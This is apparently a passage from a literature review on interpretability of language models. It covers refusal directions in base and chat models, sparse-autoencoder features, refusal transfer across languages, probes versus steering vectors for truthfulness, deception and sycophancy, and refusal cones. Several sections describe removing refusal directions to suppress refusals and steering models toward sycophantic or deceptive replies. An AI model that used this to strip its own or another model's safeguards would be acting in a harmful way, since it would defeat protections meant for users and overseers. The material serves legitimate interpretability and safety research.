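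Part of this loss is unrelated to safety. A probe for request length kept a median of 99 percent of its gap at the end of the request. At the last token before the reply, it kept 72 percent in versions that still refused and 58 percent in versions that refused less. So fine-tuning disturbs that last token in general, and Du and colleagues might have found refusal less stable than truthfulness partly because of the token position they probed. The harmfulness probe lost more than the length probe when refusal weakened, which suggests that position explains only part of the change. Cao and colleagues started from chat models, and turning a base model into a chat model may have a different effect.

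The most serious problem is that the base model's direction may not be a refusal direction. Llama base refused only 21 percent of the harmful prompts, so the mean difference mostly compares harmful and harmless requests that the model didn't refuse. The direction may capture harmfulness, which models can represent separately from refusal, or the topics that are common in harmful requests. Removing it also had little effect on the base model's own refusals.

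The choice of token makes this more likely for Llama. In the base model, the most effective direction came from a token at or near the end of the request, where Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness in chat models. In the instruct model, it came from the last token before the reply, where they found refusal. Du and colleagues may therefore have compared a harmfulness direction with a refusal direction, which would make the low similarity unsurprising. This can't explain the results for Qwen and Gemma, where both directions came from the same layer and position but the transfer was still incomplete.

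### Refusal in base models

Base models sometimes refuse. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave three base models 100 harmful requests. The models refused 48 percent on average, compared with 90 percent for the matching chat models. Both groups refused only 3 percent of harmless requests, so the base models were responding to something about the harmful ones.

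Two of the models were Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, which Du and colleagues also used. But Kissane and colleagues tested transfer in the opposite direction, from the chat model to the base model, and it worked well. Adding the chat model's refusal direction made the base models refuse more than 88 percent of harmful requests, and removing it almost eliminated their refusals. Kissane and colleagues concluded that post-training strengthened a refusal mechanism that these two models already had.

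The two studies are compatible. A chat model refuses nearly all harmful requests and almost no harmless ones, so its mean difference should contain a strong refusal signal, which can act on whatever refusal mechanism the base model has. A base model refuses inconsistently, so more of its mean difference is unrelated to refusal. Steering strength may also explain some of the difference in results. Kissane and colleagues adjusted it, while Du and colleagues added each direction at its original length. A short base direction would have had a weak effect on the chat model even if it pointed the right way.

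Factual knowledge shows the opposite pattern. Du and colleagues found that copying activations for factual statements from a base model into a post-trained one almost always worked, but copying them from the post-trained model into the base model often failed. They concluded that post-training keeps the old representations of knowledge and adds new ones. Anyone claiming that a concept "transfers" between base and chat models therefore needs to say which model the representation came from.

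The third model Kissane and colleagues tested, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on web data collected before ChatGPT came out, so it can't have learned to refuse from ChatGPT's replies. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, usually with a short, blunt statement, whereas its chat version gave long moral explanations. Adding the base model's direction often produced what Kissane and colleagues call an "incompetent refusal", in which the model claims it can't understand or fulfil the request. Removing the direction didn't stop the base model from refusing. Post-training seems to have changed refusal more in this model than in Qwen or Gemma.

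Commenters on *Base LLMs refuse too* questioned whether the newer models were really base models. Qwen2's pretraining data included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models, and Qwen 1.5's may have included something similar. Gemma 2's developers filtered unsafe text out of its pretraining data. In a follow-up check, Pythia 12B, an older model, refused 13 percent of harmful requests. When the prompt also described a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though many of the refusals were incompetent. The 48 percent average is therefore a poor guide to how often base models refuse in general.

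More recent experiments support the conclusion that post-training changes the refusal direction. Nguyen and colleagues post-trained three base models in three separate ways: supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written reasoning about whether a request is safe, and a method that learns from preferred and rejected replies. In all three models, each method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those that the other methods produced. Directions recomputed from a different sample of the prompts usually had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the originals, so the choice of prompts doesn't explain the differences. This is better evidence than the comparison of the Llama SFT and instruct models, because the same researchers trained every version on similar data, although the preference method used fewer prompts. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026)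 found that training a small OLMo 2 instruct model on the first token of refusals changes its activations in a way that partly matches its refusal direction. This suggests that the direction comes at least partly from refusal training.

### Old features in new contexts

Even if post-training produces a new refusal direction, it may build that direction from features that already exist in the base model. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can help test this, but the results depend on the data used to train the SAEs.

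In 2024, researchers trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the activations of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one using web text and the other using chatbot conversations. They then tried to reconstruct the model's refusal direction from as few features as possible. It took more than 32 features from the web-text SAE to reconstruct the direction better than a single feature from the chat SAE. The web-text SAE's closest match to the refusal direction was a feature that responded to words like "bomb" and "terrorists", while the chat SAE had a feature that responded mostly at the end of harmful requests.

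The researchers suggest that because people rarely write harmful instructions in ordinary web text, an SAE trained on it is unlikely to use one of its limited features to represent them. A standard quality measure showed only a small sign of the problem. On chat data, the web-text SAE accounted for 75 percent of the variation in the activations, compared with 81 percent for the chat SAE. Good results on concepts that are common in web text may therefore be weak evidence of how well an SAE represents refusal.

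An SAE trained on the base model's activations for chat conversations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations for web text, so the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. This suggests that the base model already has many of the components needed for that direction, although the experiment covered only one small model.

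Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) propose in *Feature Drift* that post-training mostly changes when existing features activate and creates few new ones. To test this on refusal, they trained an SAE on the Gemma 2 2B base model. They selected the 64 features whose activity rose most on harmful requests in the chat model, then repeated the selection in the base model. Only 5 features appeared in both selections.

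Galichin and colleagues then combined each selection of features to match the chat model's refusal direction as closely as possible. The features selected in the chat model gave a cosine similarity of 0.51, and adding the combined direction made the chat model refuse about half of harmless prompts. The features selected in the base model gave a similarity of 0.34 and caused refusal in fewer than 5 percent of cases.

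Feature drift could explain the results of both Du and colleagues and Kissane and colleagues. A refusal direction from the base model transfers poorly to the chat model because harmful requests activate mostly different features in the two models. The base model can still respond to the chat model's direction because it has the features that make up that direction.

However, a cosine similarity of 0.51 means that the 64 features account for only about 26 percent of the refusal direction's squared length. The rest could come from other existing features or from something that post-training added. Galichin and colleagues trained their SAE on web text, which worked poorly for reconstructing refusal in the 2024 experiment. So an SAE trained on conversations might account for more.

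### Refusal across languages

Even within one post-trained model, a refusal direction can depend on how well safety training covers a language. Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that refusal directions transfer almost perfectly between languages in which a model reliably refuses. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) extended the test to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using machine translations of the same harmful and harmless prompts.

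The model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, complied with 5 percent of harmful requests in English, 25 percent in Belarusian, 88 percent in Bashkir and 92 percent in Tajik. Ivanova then tested whether removing a direction found in one language weakened refusal in the others. Because high compliance after the removal could reflect a high starting rate, she measured each change as a share of the largest possible increase in compliance.

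On this measure, the English direction had a large effect in all four languages, and the Belarusian direction had a large effect in every language except Bashkir. The Bashkir and Tajik directions did not weaken refusal even in their own languages. Ivanova concludes that directions transfer only from languages that safety training has at least partly reached. However, the Tajik direction produced about 63 percent of the largest possible change in Belarusian, so it did contain some information about refusal.

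Adding the English direction also reduced compliance with harmful requests, from 88 to 41 percent in Bashkir and from 92 to 43 percent in Tajik. The model can therefore refuse in these languages, but without the added direction it seldom refuses harmful requests. Similarly, a base model refuses harmful requests only some of the time, and adding a direction from the chat model can make it refuse more often.

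However, Qwen's activations for harmful and harmless requests overlap heavily in Bashkir and Tajik, so the model may often fail to recognise that a request is harmful. Poor translations could contribute to this, since Ivanova checked them using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi rather than of the three languages themselves. The choice of layer may matter too. The Bashkir and English directions were almost perpendicular at the layer Ivanova used for the comparison but most similar 5 to 10 layers later, so a Bashkir direction from those later layers might transfer better.

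## Whether the best detector is also the best direction for steering

Du and colleagues used the same truthfulness direction to classify statements and to steer the model. But a direction that detects a concept well may steer the model poorly, so a developer with an accurate deception probe can't assume that steering with it would make a model more honest.

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two Gemma 2 models. Probes and mean differences detected the concepts almost equally well, with average AUROCs of 0.940 and 0.942. A language model then graded steered replies from 0 to 2, combining scores for how well they expressed the concept, how well they followed the instruction and how fluent they were. Steering with mean differences scored 0.239 on average, and steering with probes scored 0.098.

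Wu and colleagues compared two fixed directions per concept. For truthfulness and sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between a probe and the mean difference. A second study then tested whether the same gap between detecting and steering appears for deception and other safety-relevant behaviours.

### From a probe to the mean difference

The mean difference doesn't depend on how much activations vary within each class. Suppose one number in an activation is higher for favourable reviews but also changes a lot with the topic. A good probe gives this number less weight than the mean difference does, because the topic adds noise to the score.

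Sadeghi and Becker make this adjustment with the formula

w ∝ (S + λI)⁻¹ d.

Here d is the mean difference and S is the within-class covariance, a matrix that shows how much each number varies among examples of the same class and how the numbers vary together. Adding λI, where I is the identity matrix, adds λ to every variance. When λ is small, the formula gives less weight to noisy numbers. When λ is very large, the differences between the variances hardly matter, and w points in nearly the same direction as d.

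Suppose an activation has two independent, normally distributed components, d = (1, 1), and the within-class variances are 9 and 1. With λ = 0, the formula divides each component of d by its variance, which gives (1/9, 1), the same direction as (1, 9).

How well a direction separates the classes depends on the gap between their average scores divided by the standard deviation within a class. For (1, 9), the gap is 1×1 + 9×1 = 10 and the variance is 1²×9 + 9²×1 = 90, so the separation is 10/√90, or 1.05. For the mean difference, the gap is 2 and the variance is 10, so the separation is 0.63. The AUROC is the standard normal cumulative probability at the separation divided by √2.

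| λ | Direction | AUROC | Cosine similarity with mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 9) | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 5 | (3, 7) | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Very large | (1, 1) | 0.67 | 1 |

### Why a better detector can steer less well

In the example, adding (1, 1) moves the average negative activation to the average positive one. Adding a vector of the same length along (1, 9), about (0.16, 1.41), barely changes the first number and moves the second too far. If the model's output depends on how far the activation moves along the mean difference, this vector has only 78 percent of the effect, because its cosine similarity with the mean difference is 0.78.

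The first number varies too much to be a good clue to the class, but the model may still use it. Unlike a probe, a steering vector doesn't have to tell examples apart despite that variation, because it adds the same amount to every example.

A probe can give weight to a number in the model's activations that doesn't differ between the classes. Suppose one number depends on both the concept and the topic, and a second depends only on the topic. Subtracting some of the second from the first makes the probe more accurate because it removes noise caused by the topic. But steering along the part of the probe that uses the second number would change the model's representation of the topic, not the concept.

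The two directions coincide if all the numbers in the activations vary equally and independently within each class, so how much they differ should depend on the concept and the model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the directions given by logistic regression and the mean difference. For compassion, their average cosine similarity was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, where the activations for honest and dishonest text were harder to separate.

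### A fixed side effect

A stronger push usually changes the output more, so a direction can look better simply because it disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared all directions at the same level of side effects. To measure side effects, they steered the model on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to calculate how much its next-token probabilities changed. They tried each direction at six strengths and estimated its effect on the concept at the strength where the divergence reached a small, fixed value.

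For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the log-probability of a true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, the model read the first 24 words of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the effect was the change in the odds of words like "great" against words like "terrible". Both measures can change even when the answer the model would give stays the same.

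The budget has a limitation too. Two directions that disturb neutral sentences equally might disturb the task itself by different amounts.

### Results for truthfulness and sentiment

The experiments used instruct models from three families: LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The table gives the AUROC of the best probe, then the steering effects at three values of λ. The steering effects are relative to that of the mean difference, so a value of 1 means the two are equally strong. τ is the average within-class variance, which is 5 in the worked example.

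| Concept | Model | AUROC of best probe | Steering, λ = τ | Steering, λ = 10τ | Steering, λ = 100τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 0.960 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.961 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.968 | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 0.981 | 0.76 | 1.21 | 1.29 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.966 | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.51 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.978 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.16 |

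The best probes were at λ = τ or 3τ, while the strongest steering directions were between 10τ and 316τ, closer to the mean difference. The mean difference was a worse probe in every case. In Gemma, its AUROCs were only 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, yet it still steered the model.

Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten layers per model, using fewer directions. The best steering directions were closer to the mean difference in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of LLaMA, where the mean difference didn't steer at all.

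Several directions can be too close to the best one to tell apart, so the comparison uses a range of directions for detection and another for steering. The two ranges did not overlap in 55 of the 59 combinations. In the other four, at least one direction was close to the best at both detection and steering.

The results also support the explanation in the worked example. Sadeghi and Becker predicted each direction's steering effect from its cosine similarity with the mean difference and the strength the budget allowed. Across the 14 directions, the predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 or higher in every model and for both concepts. Directions near the probe end had cosine similarities of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, so the potential loss is much larger than in the example. But the predictions were too low for sentiment and for Gemma, so the steering effect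 doesn't depend only on movement along the mean difference.

The best steering direction seemed to differ between truthfulness and sentiment. For truthfulness, no direction was clearly better than the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two steered 27 to 56 percent more strongly on new data.

Much of this contrast came from the choice of texts. The sentiment probe was built on longer review excerpts than those in the steering prompts. When both used the same text, the effect of the direction at λ = τ on sentiment fell to 22 to 54 percent of the mean difference's effect. The advantage of the intermediate direction disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The best probes and the best steering directions still differed for both concepts in all three models, but which direction steered best, and by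 how much, depended on details of the experiment.

### A concept closer to refusal

Sadeghi and Becker studied a third concept, "unknown", by asking the models 4,000 factual questions and allowing "I don't know" as an answer. To find the direction, they compared questions for which none of six attempts was correct with questions for which at least one was. The models declined to answer most questions in the first group, so the direction largely reflects declining. This makes "unknown" more like refusal than sentiment is.

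Steering along the mean difference made the models decline to answer more of the questions they had previously got wrong. The rate rose by 18 to 44 percentage points where their answers had been inconsistent, but by only 2 to 5 points where they had repeated the wrong answer in at least four of five further attempts.

The gap between detecting and steering was less clear than for truthfulness and sentiment. On the inconsistent answers, the probe direction raised the rate of declining by 32 points in LLaMA, while the mean difference raised it by 44. In Qwen and Gemma, the two directions were about equally effective. So even within this study, the result for the two easier concepts did not reliably predict the result for the third.

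### Moving directions between models

Detection and steering also differed when Sadeghi and Becker moved directions between model families. Unlike a base model and its instruct version, models from different families don't share an activation space, so a direction can't be copied unchanged from one to another. Sadeghi and Becker therefore used neutral text to fit a linear map from each model's activations to every other model's.

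A steering vector was moved from LLaMA to Qwen by applying the map from LLaMA to Qwen. A LLaMA probe was used on Qwen by converting Qwen's activations into LLaMA's space and scoring them there.

Transferred probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probes. Transferred mean differences kept 44 to 93 percent of the steering effect and did worse than the corresponding probe in 11 of 12 cases. A developer might therefore be able to reuse a sentiment detector on another model but still need to compute a new steering vector.

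The evidence for this difference is weaker than the count of 11 suggests. The 12 cases involve only three models, and nine of the cases were inconclusive by criteria set in advance. AUROC also changes little near its maximum, which hides some of the probes' losses. On a scale without this problem, the probes kept 65 to 79 percent of their separation and did better than the steering vectors in nine cases. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text, which may have weakened the steering vectors.

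Sadeghi and Becker note that other concepts, base models and larger models may behave differently. They advise only against reusing a probe direction for steering without checking how well it steers. At least one larger model shows the same gap. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) compared ways to suppress Llama-3.1-70B's use of tools on maths problems. A probe separated the relevant activations perfectly, while the mean difference had an AUROC of 0.945. Yet with vectors of equal length, the mean difference suppressed tool use far more, with average use of 0.235 compared with 1.235 under the probe direction.

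### Deception, high stakes and sycophancy

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested three safety-relevant concepts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

- **Deception.** The training examples contained the beginning of a true fact, after an instruction to be either an honest or a deceptive assistant.
- **High-stakes awareness.** This concerns whether a situation could have serious consequences. One pair contrasted a request to assess the risk of a dam failing with a request to help design a park.
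- **Sycophancy.** A professor stated a false belief, such as that Bishkek is in Germany, and the assistant either agreed or gave the correct answer. The non-sycophantic examples also included replies that agreed with a true belief.

Bajwa and Poesio compared the mean difference with logistic regression. They computed each from the last token and from the average over all relevant tokens, and they also trained a logistic regression that learned how much weight to give each token. They tested all five versions as detectors but steered only with the two averaged versions and the learned-weight version.

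To measure steering, they showed the model a text without the behaviour, steered its activations for that text, and asked the model whether the text had the behaviour. A score of 0 means steering didn't change the model's answer, and a score of 1 means it changed the answer as much as replacing the text with one that has the behaviour would.

The table gives results on data that differed from the training data. The steering scores are for the strongest positive push, which was twice the gap between the two classes' averages.

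| Behaviour | Measure | Mean difference | Logistic regression | Logistic regression, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception (role-play) | AUROC | 0.654 | 0.706 | 0.657 |
| Deception (role-play) | Steering score | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| High stakes (conversations) | AUROC | 0.737 | 0.774 | 0.755 |
| High stakes (conversations) | Steering score | 1.34 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Sycophancy (arithmetic) | AUROC | 0.802 | 0.825 | 0.861 |
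| Sycophancy (arithmetic) | Steering score | 0.40 | Near 0 | 0.77 |

For deception and high stakes, logistic regression detected best and the mean difference steered best. The evidence is stronger for high stakes. Logistic regression's detection advantage there is small but clear, since the 95 percent confidence intervals don't overlap, and the mean difference scored four times as high as logistic regression on steering.

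For deception, the intervals overlap. On a second deception test with only 54 examples, the mean difference was both the best detector (AUROC 0.992) and the best steering direction, though its steering score was only 0.05. The evidence for the pattern in deception therefore comes mostly from the role-play data, where none of the probes was very accurate.

### The reversal for sycophancy

Bajwa and Poesio say that sycophancy reverses the pattern. The best detector was the last-token mean difference, with an AUROC of 0.879, while the best steering direction came from logistic regression with learned weights.

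They think the data explain part of this. The sycophantic and truthful replies followed the same template and usually differed only in the final word, such as "Germany" or "Kyrgyzstan". Averaging over the whole reply mixes this word with many that carry no information about sycophancy, which weakens both averaged directions. The learned weights can avoid this. In one example, the probe gave 38 percent of the weight to the token with the answer.

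Bajwa and Poesio never steered with the last-token mean difference, so they couldn't tell whether it would also have been the best direction for steering. Among the three directions they tested for both detecting and steering, the one with learned weights was best at both. The results therefore show that the gap between the best detector and the best steering direction can disappear when one method makes better use of the data. They don't show that sycophancy needs a different kind of direction for steering than deception does.

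*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes other work on sycophancy, in which Genadi and colleagues could detect sycophancy with linear probes in the residual stream, but steering along the probe directions failed. Steering worked only in a small set of attention heads, the units that make up a layer's attention component.

### Changing a judgment or changing behaviour

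Bajwa and Poesio's steering scores measure whether the model labels a text as deceptive, high-stakes or sycophantic, not whether the model behaves that way itself. To test behaviour, they also had the steered model write replies, which another language model rated from 1 to 10.

In the role-play tests, the deception rating was 6.7 without steering and stayed within 1.3 points of that with every direction and strength. On the conversations, the mean-difference direction had a steering score of 1.34 for high stakes but raised the rating of the replies only from 1.7 to 2.4. It worked better on situations like those in the training data, where it raised the rating from 4.1 to 7.5, while the other two directions raised it to about 5.3.

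For sycophancy, the two measures gave opposite results. Pushing the model one class gap along the mean difference raised the sycophancy rating of its replies from 1.0 to 9.4, although the replies also became less coherent. The same push had a steering score of −0.92, meaning the model became less likely to call the text sycophantic. The direction with learned weights had the best steering scores but left the replies about as truthful as before. Only the mean difference made the replies sycophantic, and only at a strength of one class gap. At twice that strength, the replies were incoherent.

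These ratings are rough because each one averages just 24 replies and Bajwa and Poesio didn't check the rating model against human judgments. But the ratings show that the best steering direction depends on whether the goal is to change how a model judges a text or what the model does.

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, found a gap between detecting and steering deception in a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which had an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. Probes detected deception well from the tokens of the reply, with an AUROC of 0.981, but poorly from the last token of the prompt, with an AUROC of 0.604. Yet mean differences from that last prompt token were the most effective for steering. Subtracting one of them turned 86 percent of fabricated replies honest, compared with an average of 35 percent for random directions. The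 test included few fabricated replies, so these percentages are imprecise. The gap here concerns where in the text researchers compute a direction, rather than which formula they use.

### How far the finding carries over

The two main studies are hard to compare directly. Sadeghi and Becker held the side effect fixed and used the same layer for detecting and steering, but Bajwa and Poesio did neither. For high stakes, Bajwa and Poesio probed layer 20 but steered layers 6 to 10, with a new direction at each layer. They also chose these layers by how well the mean difference performed, which may have favoured it. They tested only one model, with 8 billion parameters.

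Neither study tested refusal or harmfulness. High-stakes awareness is probably the closest concept to harmfulness, since both are judgments about a situation or a request, and it showed the clearest gap. But a high-stakes request can be harmless, as when a user with good intentions asks about a dam at risk of failing, so a model may represent the two concepts differently.

The closest evidence on refusal is in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026). Kazei studied how Qwen3-1.7B declines questions about recent events, usually with a reply that begins "As of my knowledge cutoff", and compared six candidate directions. One of the probe directions separated these refusals from wrong answers as well as any other direction, but it had the least effect on how the model began its reply.

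Two directions were better for steering than the mean difference in this case. An SAE feature linked to the word "as" and a vector that Kazei had optimised to produce the usual opening words both changed the first word more efficiently. But changing the opening often didn't change the outcome. A strong push along a probe direction made 97 percent of previously wrong replies begin like a refusal, but only 30 percent ended up as refusals. The rest went on to give an answer. Kazei didn't test whether this kind of refusal shares a direction with refusals of harmful requests.

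Arditi and colleagues partly avoided this problem for refusals of harmful requests, because they chose their direction by its effect on refusal rather than by how well it separated harmful from harmless prompts. Their direction is therefore good evidence about what changes refusal in those models, but the experiment wasn't designed to find the best detector of refusal.

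## How many directions sentiment, truth and refusal need

The studies of probes and steering vectors mostly looked for one direction per concept, but a concept may need more. Several directions span a subspace, such as a plane, whose dimension is the smallest number of directions that can span it. Researchers have reported one dimension for sentiment, two for truth and up to five for refusal. But the studies counted different things, so we can't conclude from these numbers alone that refusal is more complicated than sentiment, or that a result about sentiment's single direction wouldn't carry over to refusal.

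### Sentiment

Tigges and colleagues concluded that a single direction "mostly captures" sentiment. They tested this on film reviews that Pythia-2.8B had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100 percent. Removing the direction lowered accuracy to 62 percent, a loss of 38 of the 50 points above chance, or 76 percent. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1 percent. The remaining 12 points must come from something outside the sentiment direction.

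Tigges and colleagues also looked for extra dimensions. They trained a direction on template reviews so that swapping activations along it between a positive and a negative text would reverse the model's prediction. This worked on real reviews 53.5 percent of the time, compared with 49.0 percent for a two-dimensional subspace trained the same way and 39.4 percent for a three-dimensional one. A larger subspace need not do worse, since it could contain the best single direction and others that have no effect, so the extra dimensions probably fitted quirks of the template reviews. This method found no useful second dimension, but sentiment may still have one.

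They thought their sentiment direction might be only the main component of several that the model uses for different sentiment tasks. They also found a separate direction for emotionally charged words, whether pleasant or unpleasant. The sentiment direction distinguishes "wonderful" from "awful", while the other distinguishes both words from "table". Sentiment therefore has one dimension or two, depending on whether the concept includes neutral words.

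Another approach is to count how many directions the activations spread along. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, used conceptors, filters that keep many directions at once and multiply each by a number between 0 and 1. If σ is the average squared activation along a direction, the multiplier is

σ / (σ + 1/α²),

where α is a setting that the researcher chooses. The sum of the multipliers is an effective number of directions. With α at 10, sentiment had a lower number than political leaning, and political leaning a lower one than depression. The numbers themselves mean little because they depend on α. A direction with σ = 0.01 counts as half a dimension when α is 10, but as 0.04 when α is 2 and 0.96 when α is 50.

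Spread also includes variation unrelated to the concept. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues later note in *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) that a conceptor built only from the two class averages always has exactly one dimension, whatever the concept. Any additional dimensions come from differences among texts of the same class, which may reflect topic or wording.

To test whether the extra directions were useful, they computed 20 directions from reviews in two domains and compared them with the mean difference in a third. Across five models, the 20 directions captured between 43 and 96 percent of the mean difference's squared length. Directions from texts that expressed sentiment captured more of it than directions from neutral texts on the same topics, so at least some of the 20 carry information about sentiment, though the test doesn't show how many.

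Counting how many directions are needed to explain most of the variation can give a meaningless number. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) describes an attempt to find the dimension of moral content in OLMo-3 this way. Explaining 90 percent of the variation took 385 of 4,096 directions. But the subspace they spanned wasn't specific to morality, since directions for refusal and persona, and even random directions, also lay largely inside it.

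### Truth and negation

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) proposed a two-dimensional subspace for truth because probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. To see how this can happen, suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The second is 2 if the statement names a city and the country it is in, and −2 if it names a city and some other country.

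| Statement | Activation | Score along (1, 2) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The mean difference between the two affirmative statements is (2, 4), which points the same way as (1, 2). This direction separates those two statements but ranks the false negated statement above the true one, because it mostly measures whether the city and country match. The mean difference computed from all four statements is (2, 0), which ranks every true statement above every false one.

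Real models can behave the same way. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, computed a direction from affirmative statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its AUROC was 0.981 on other affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, so it nearly always ranked a false negated statement above a true one. A direction computed from both kinds reached 0.954 on the negated statements. Marks and Tegmark (2023) had already found that training on statements and their opposites helps truth probes generalise.

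Two dimensions are needed to describe how the activations of true and false statements differ across affirmative and negated sentences, but one direction is enough to tell true statements from false ones if the training data include negations.

Even the two-dimensional description holds only for some layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* measured how much of the truth-related variation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lies along two directions. The general direction separates true from false statements whether they are affirmative or negated, while the reversing direction flips between the two forms. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38 percent of the variation and the general one about 10 percent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33 percent. By the middle layers, the general direction dominated. The two-dimensional result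 therefore seems to describe a stage of processing before the model has fully combined the fact with the negation.

Post-training also affects how well probes trained on simple statements work on negated ones. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested such probes on two base models, OLMo 2 and Apertus. True negated statements scored on average 1.28 standard deviations below false ones in OLMo 2 and 1.43 below in Apertus. After supervised fine-tuning, they scored 0.69 and 3.05 standard deviations above. Other probes could separate true from false negated statements perfectly even in the base models, so the information was already there. These results fit the suggestion in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that a probe's success with negation depends more on the model than on the probe.

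A direction that handles negation can still fail on other statements. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* includes statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on these statements reached an AUROC of 0.82 on them, but a probe trained on the same kind of statement about two cities, which a model can check without counting, reached only 0.57. There may therefore be no single direction for truth in general, even if one is enough for simple statements with and without "not".

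Vicidomini also tried to measure how much of truth one direction captures, by comparing a direction computed from matched pairs of statements with a logistic regression probe. On well-known facts, the direction had an AUROC of 0.938 and the probe 0.989. On a mixture of two question sets, the direction had 0.638 and the probe 0.841. Vicidomini reads the larger gap on the mixture as a sign that truth takes more dimensions in varied material. But a logistic regression probe also scores activations along a single direction, so the gap shows that the first direction was a poor choice for that material, not that a probe needs two directions.

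### Cones of refusal directions

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues concluded that a single direction mediates refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) asked whether other directions could do the same. They used optimisation, rather than average activations, to search for directions that increase refusal when added and reduce it when removed, with little effect on replies to harmless requests.

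They then looked for regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone consists of several perpendicular directions and all their mixtures with weights of zero or more. For the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane where neither coordinate is negative. The definition excludes negative weights because reversing a refusal direction would reduce refusal instead of increasing it.

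To test a cone, Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 directions from it at random and measured the effect of removing each. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. The directions in larger cones were less reliable, especially in small models. Results for Gemma 2 2B were much worse beyond four dimensions.

The dimension of a refusal cone counts alternatives, since any direction in the cone is supposed to control refusal alone. A five-dimensional cone therefore doesn't mean that controlling refusal takes five directions, or even that the model's decision depends on more than one. Suppose a model refuses whenever two numbers in its activation add up to more than 3. A harmful request gives (2, 2) and a harmless one gives (0, 0). Setting either number to zero lowers the harmful request's total to 2, so the model answers. Removing any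 direction between these two also lowers the total to 2 or less. The cone has two dimensions, yet the decision depends only on the total, which is a score along (1, 1). In a larger space, five perpendicular directions can each have a cosine similarity of 0.45 with the single direction that determines refusal.

Showing that refusal involves separate mechanisms takes a stricter test than finding perpendicular directions. Removing one direction leaves the score along a perpendicular direction unchanged at that layer, but later layers can mix the two. Suppose an activation is (2, 1) and the next layer adds half the first number to the second, giving (2, 2). If an experimenter sets the first number to zero before that layer, the result is (0, 1), so the second number is 1 instead of 2 even though the experimenter changed only the first.

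In real models, Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the mean difference, but removing either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore call two directions representationally independent only if, at every layer studied, removing either one leaves the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged.

Several refusal directions came close to meeting this standard. Each affected refusal more than random directions did, though those found later in the search had smaller effects. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together had a larger effect, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the mean difference. Combining mean differences from different layers did not increase the effect. These results are fairly good evidence that several mechanisms contribute to refusal. They are still compatible with a single decision, because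 a model could compute the two numbers in the example separately and then add them.

### The same test for truth

Researchers applied the cone method to refusal before truth, the reverse of the usual order. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) gave five models simple statements about cities, chemical elements and animals, and allowed only "Yes" or "No" as an answer. They then removed a direction and measured how many correct answers became wrong.

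One direction was enough to change at least 98.6 percent of the answers in every model. With five-dimensional cones, the average over random directions was still 100 percent in Qwen 2.5 7B and 97.3 percent in Gemma 2 9B. In the smaller Gemma 2 2B, the average fell from 100 percent with two dimensions to 27.1 percent with five. In Qwen 2.5 3B, it was only 45 to 79 percent with two or more dimensions.

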